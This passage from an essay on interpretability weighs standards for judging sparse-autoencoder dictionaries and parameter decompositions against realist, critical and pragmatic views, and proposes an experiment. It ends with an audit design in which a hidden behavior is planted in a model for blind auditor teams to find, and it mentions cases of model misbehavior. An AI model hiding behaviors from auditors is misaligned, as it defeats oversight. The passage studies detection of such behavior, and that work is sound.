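With separate encoding, the compound dictionary has a much shorter description length. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that a hierarchical code for "dog" and "poodle" is shorter still, which would favor the other dictionary. But the compound dictionary can also be coded hierarchically, and the two lengths are then exactly equal. Each dictionary's activations can be worked out from the other's, so both contain the same information and have the same description length under the best possible code. Description length can therefore distinguish two such dictionaries only when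 the researcher restricts the code.

Ayonrinde and colleagues require that a person can understand each latent, or each small tree of latents, without knowing what the others do. This is a sensible requirement for an explanation, but it comes from the needs of human readers and not from the model. The block-size comparison by Fel and colleagues also depends on human choices, since they had to decide how to encode blocks and how accurate a reconstruction must be. Description length therefore relies on assumptions, but they are written into the code, where others can examine them.

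### Tests on the model's own computation

Everything so far uses only activation vectors. To meet a causal standard, a decomposition must match what the rest of the network does with those vectors.

In 2024, Braun and others proposed end-to-end sparse autoencoders. They train these by inserting the reconstruction into the language model, running the later layers, and penalizing the change in the model's predictions rather than only the distance between the reconstruction and the original activation. This removes the usual assumption that errors of equal size matter equally.

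However, end-to-end training can't distinguish between dictionaries that both reconstruct the activations exactly, because the later layers then receive identical inputs. It would not distinguish the true dictionary in the earlier example of features that always occur together, with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, from its rival, with directions $(1, -0.2)$ and $(-0.2, 1)$.

Intervening on one latent at a time does distinguish the true dictionary from its rival. Suppose one neuron in the next layer depends only on the first coordinate and another only on the second, and the input is $(1, 1)$. Removing the true dictionary's first latent leaves $(0, 1)$, which changes only the first neuron's input. The rival dictionary describes the same input as 1.25 times each of its latents, so removing its first latent leaves $(-0.25, 1.25)$, which changes the input to both neurons. If each latent should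 influence as few later computations as possible, this test selects the true dictionary because of the network's weights, not the statistics of the text. The rule is still a preference for sparsity, applied to effects instead of activations.

Parameter decomposition goes further and splits the weights themselves. In Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced in 2025, each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple pieces:

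$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

A small helper network estimates how important each piece is on a given input, as a number $g_c(x)$ from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1 and penalizes any resulting change in the output. Any fraction of a piece with importance 0 must therefore be removable without changing the output, while a piece with importance 1 stays whole. Another penalty keeps the total importance low, so only a few pieces count as necessary for each input.

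This method is attractive because its units are parts of the actual computation. The pieces must add up to the original weights, which leaves no unexplained remainder, and the method doesn't claim that activation vectors are sums of concept directions. But the penalty on total importance is effectively a sparsity mechanism. The strength of that penalty, the simple form of the pieces and the choice of training inputs could all affect how the method divides the network, so moving from activations to weights may not remove the problem.

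Causal tests are also less selective than they sound. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could list the candidate explanations one by one. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly without the rest. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

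They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions, replacing the neurons' values with those from another input and checking that the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Across many networks, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second.

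These counts overstate the practical problem somewhat, since many of the explanations probably differ only in minor details. The number also fell when Méloux and colleagues trained the network on up to four logic gates at once, which suggests that networks trained on many tasks, as language models are, allow fewer competing explanations. Still, when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the smallest circuit would not help much, because they question why one extra node should rule out an entirely different explanation.

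One proposed remedy is to require an explanation to account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. Parameter decomposition partly meets this requirement, because its pieces must add up to all the network's weights. Counting how many different parameter decompositions of the XOR network pass the method's own tests would show whether the requirement is strict enough.

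### Treating a dictionary as a hypothesis

If every standard brings assumptions with it, researchers can at least state them explicitly so that others can challenge them. Fel and colleagues describe a method such as an SAE as a hypothesis about the process that generated the activations. They also present their own model, a sum of manifolds, as a proposal that real activations need not fit exactly.

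*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) turns this attitude into a procedure. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had deliberately used a common analysis that ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same weakness, because SAEs and other methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They propose treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives.

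If a researcher tests 16,384 latents for a link with some behavior and accepts results that would occur by chance 1% of the time, about 164 latents will pass even if none has any link, which is reason for some caution. An untrained network, which Gerasimov and colleagues used as a control, is a useful comparison. It is better still to test against a specific rival explanation, as Gupta and colleagues did when they tested a continuous circle of weekdays against seven separate states.

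This approach is also limited, because researchers can only test the alternatives they have thought of. If those mechanisms all fail to detect the same features, comparing them will not point to a mechanism that would. But the approach is feasible, unlike an assumption-free method.

### Realists, critics and pragmatists

Researchers disagree about whether any of these standards corresponds to something real. Realists think that a network has its own units and that a good method would find them. Peng and colleagues hold one version of this view, postulating atomic features. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the units are the network's neurons, so no learned dictionary is needed, and that the field gave up on neurons too early.

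His main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Early researchers could interpret almost no neurons in its last layer. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He explains many apparently unrelated responses as offshoots. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which contains no "iy".

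Everyone who opens the same model finds the same neurons, an invariance that no SAE can match. But Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job. His argument is also about neurons, whereas many SAEs describe the vectors passed between layers, whose coordinates need not mean anything. Identifying the neurons also doesn't settle how many concepts there are. Fel, Cammarata and their co-authors describe InceptionV1's many curve-detecting neurons as readings from a single continuous structure.

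The critics doubt that there is a list of units to find. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, accepts the weak linear representation hypothesis but rejects the strong one, along with the assumption that each direction has a simple meaning of its own. Some program variables, such as a loop counter, have a clear role but correspond to nothing in the input or output, so looking at the texts that activate them would reveal little.

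Smith's deeper objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may contain an explicit representation of the board, but it also needs a way to use that representation. If every such step required another explicit representation, the chain would never end, so at some point the program must simply respond correctly. Its knowledge of how a knight moves may lie in many small circuits rather than in any "knight" feature. Dennett calls such knowledge tacit. If much of a model's knowledge is tacit, the dictionaries from every sparsity mechanism could match perfectly and still omit it.

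Smith has since become more confident, writing in a later review of his own essay that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong". The regress argument seems to me too weak to justify that confidence. It shows that explicit features can't be the whole explanation, but a realist can accept this and say that the weights respond to features. Smith considers a version that makes no claims about meaning more defensible, though he doubts that one too.

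Features can also be explicit without forming a dictionary. Later neurons might read $x_1$, $x_2$ and the sum $x_1 + x_2$ from the same vector and use each for a different purpose. All three variables would be readable, but adding up a contribution for each would count the same activity twice. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the vector as a sum of parts, and a variable the model reads need not be one of those parts.

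Pragmatists set the question aside and ask whether an explanation helps someone predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues note a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient.

Two leading groups have moved in this direction. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team, which includes Smith, turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now puts more weight on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason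 is that newer models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less. Another is the need to investigate actual cases of misbehavior.

These reasons are about urgency and don't show that models lack units of their own. The pragmatic standard also gives up the early hope of a complete list of units that would let an auditor say what a model lacks.

### An experiment that could separate them

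A useful experiment would begin with networks whose workings researchers already know. For example, three small networks could each compute the parity of three bits, which is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. The first network computes whether the first two bits differ, then compares the result with the third bit. The second counts the ones and outputs 1 if the count is 1 or 3. The third has a separate unit for each of the four input patterns with odd parity. All three give the same output on all eight possible inputs.

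A method that reports the variable "the first two bits differ" in all three networks describes the task rather than the networks. In the counting network, the inputs 100 and 001 produce the same count, but the first two bits differ only in 100, so the counting step loses that variable. Any standard that can't distinguish these networks is unsuited to ontology claims, however well it does on reconstruction or agreement.

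Researchers would then apply the surviving methods to a language model. They would train several dictionaries with each mechanism, including signed and block-sparse ones, add a parameter decomposition, and adjust them all to preserve the model's predictions equally well. The interesting cases are those where two methods divide the same activity differently. For example, one method might divide it into "dog" and "poodle", and another into "poodle" and "other dog".

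Each division implies a prediction that researchers could write down beforehand. Suppose they train a small edit that makes the model attribute an invented property to terriers, spaniels and other dogs, but leave poodles out of the training texts. The edit should carry over to poodles if the model uses one "dog" variable, but not if it uses an "other dog" variable. Researchers could divide the same subspace along random axes as a baseline, and repeat the test with several unrelated edits to guard against a lucky result.

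Realists should expect one division to predict the results of many edits, at several later layers. They should also expect dictionaries from different mechanisms to move towards that division as they improve. Smith's view suggests that for some abilities no division will predict much better than the random one, even though the model's behavior is perfectly regular. If the best division changed from one edit to the next, that would favor the view that units depend on the purpose of the explanation.

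Pragmatism is a policy rather than a claim about models, so no result could refute it. But the experiment could measure what researchers lose by following it. Researchers could plant a hidden behavior in the model and ask separate teams of auditors to look for it without being told what it is. Some teams would use the dictionary that best predicted the edits, others one that predicted them badly, and others simpler tools. If the best dictionary gave its teams no advantage, finding the model's own units would have little practical value for audits of this kind, even if such units exist.
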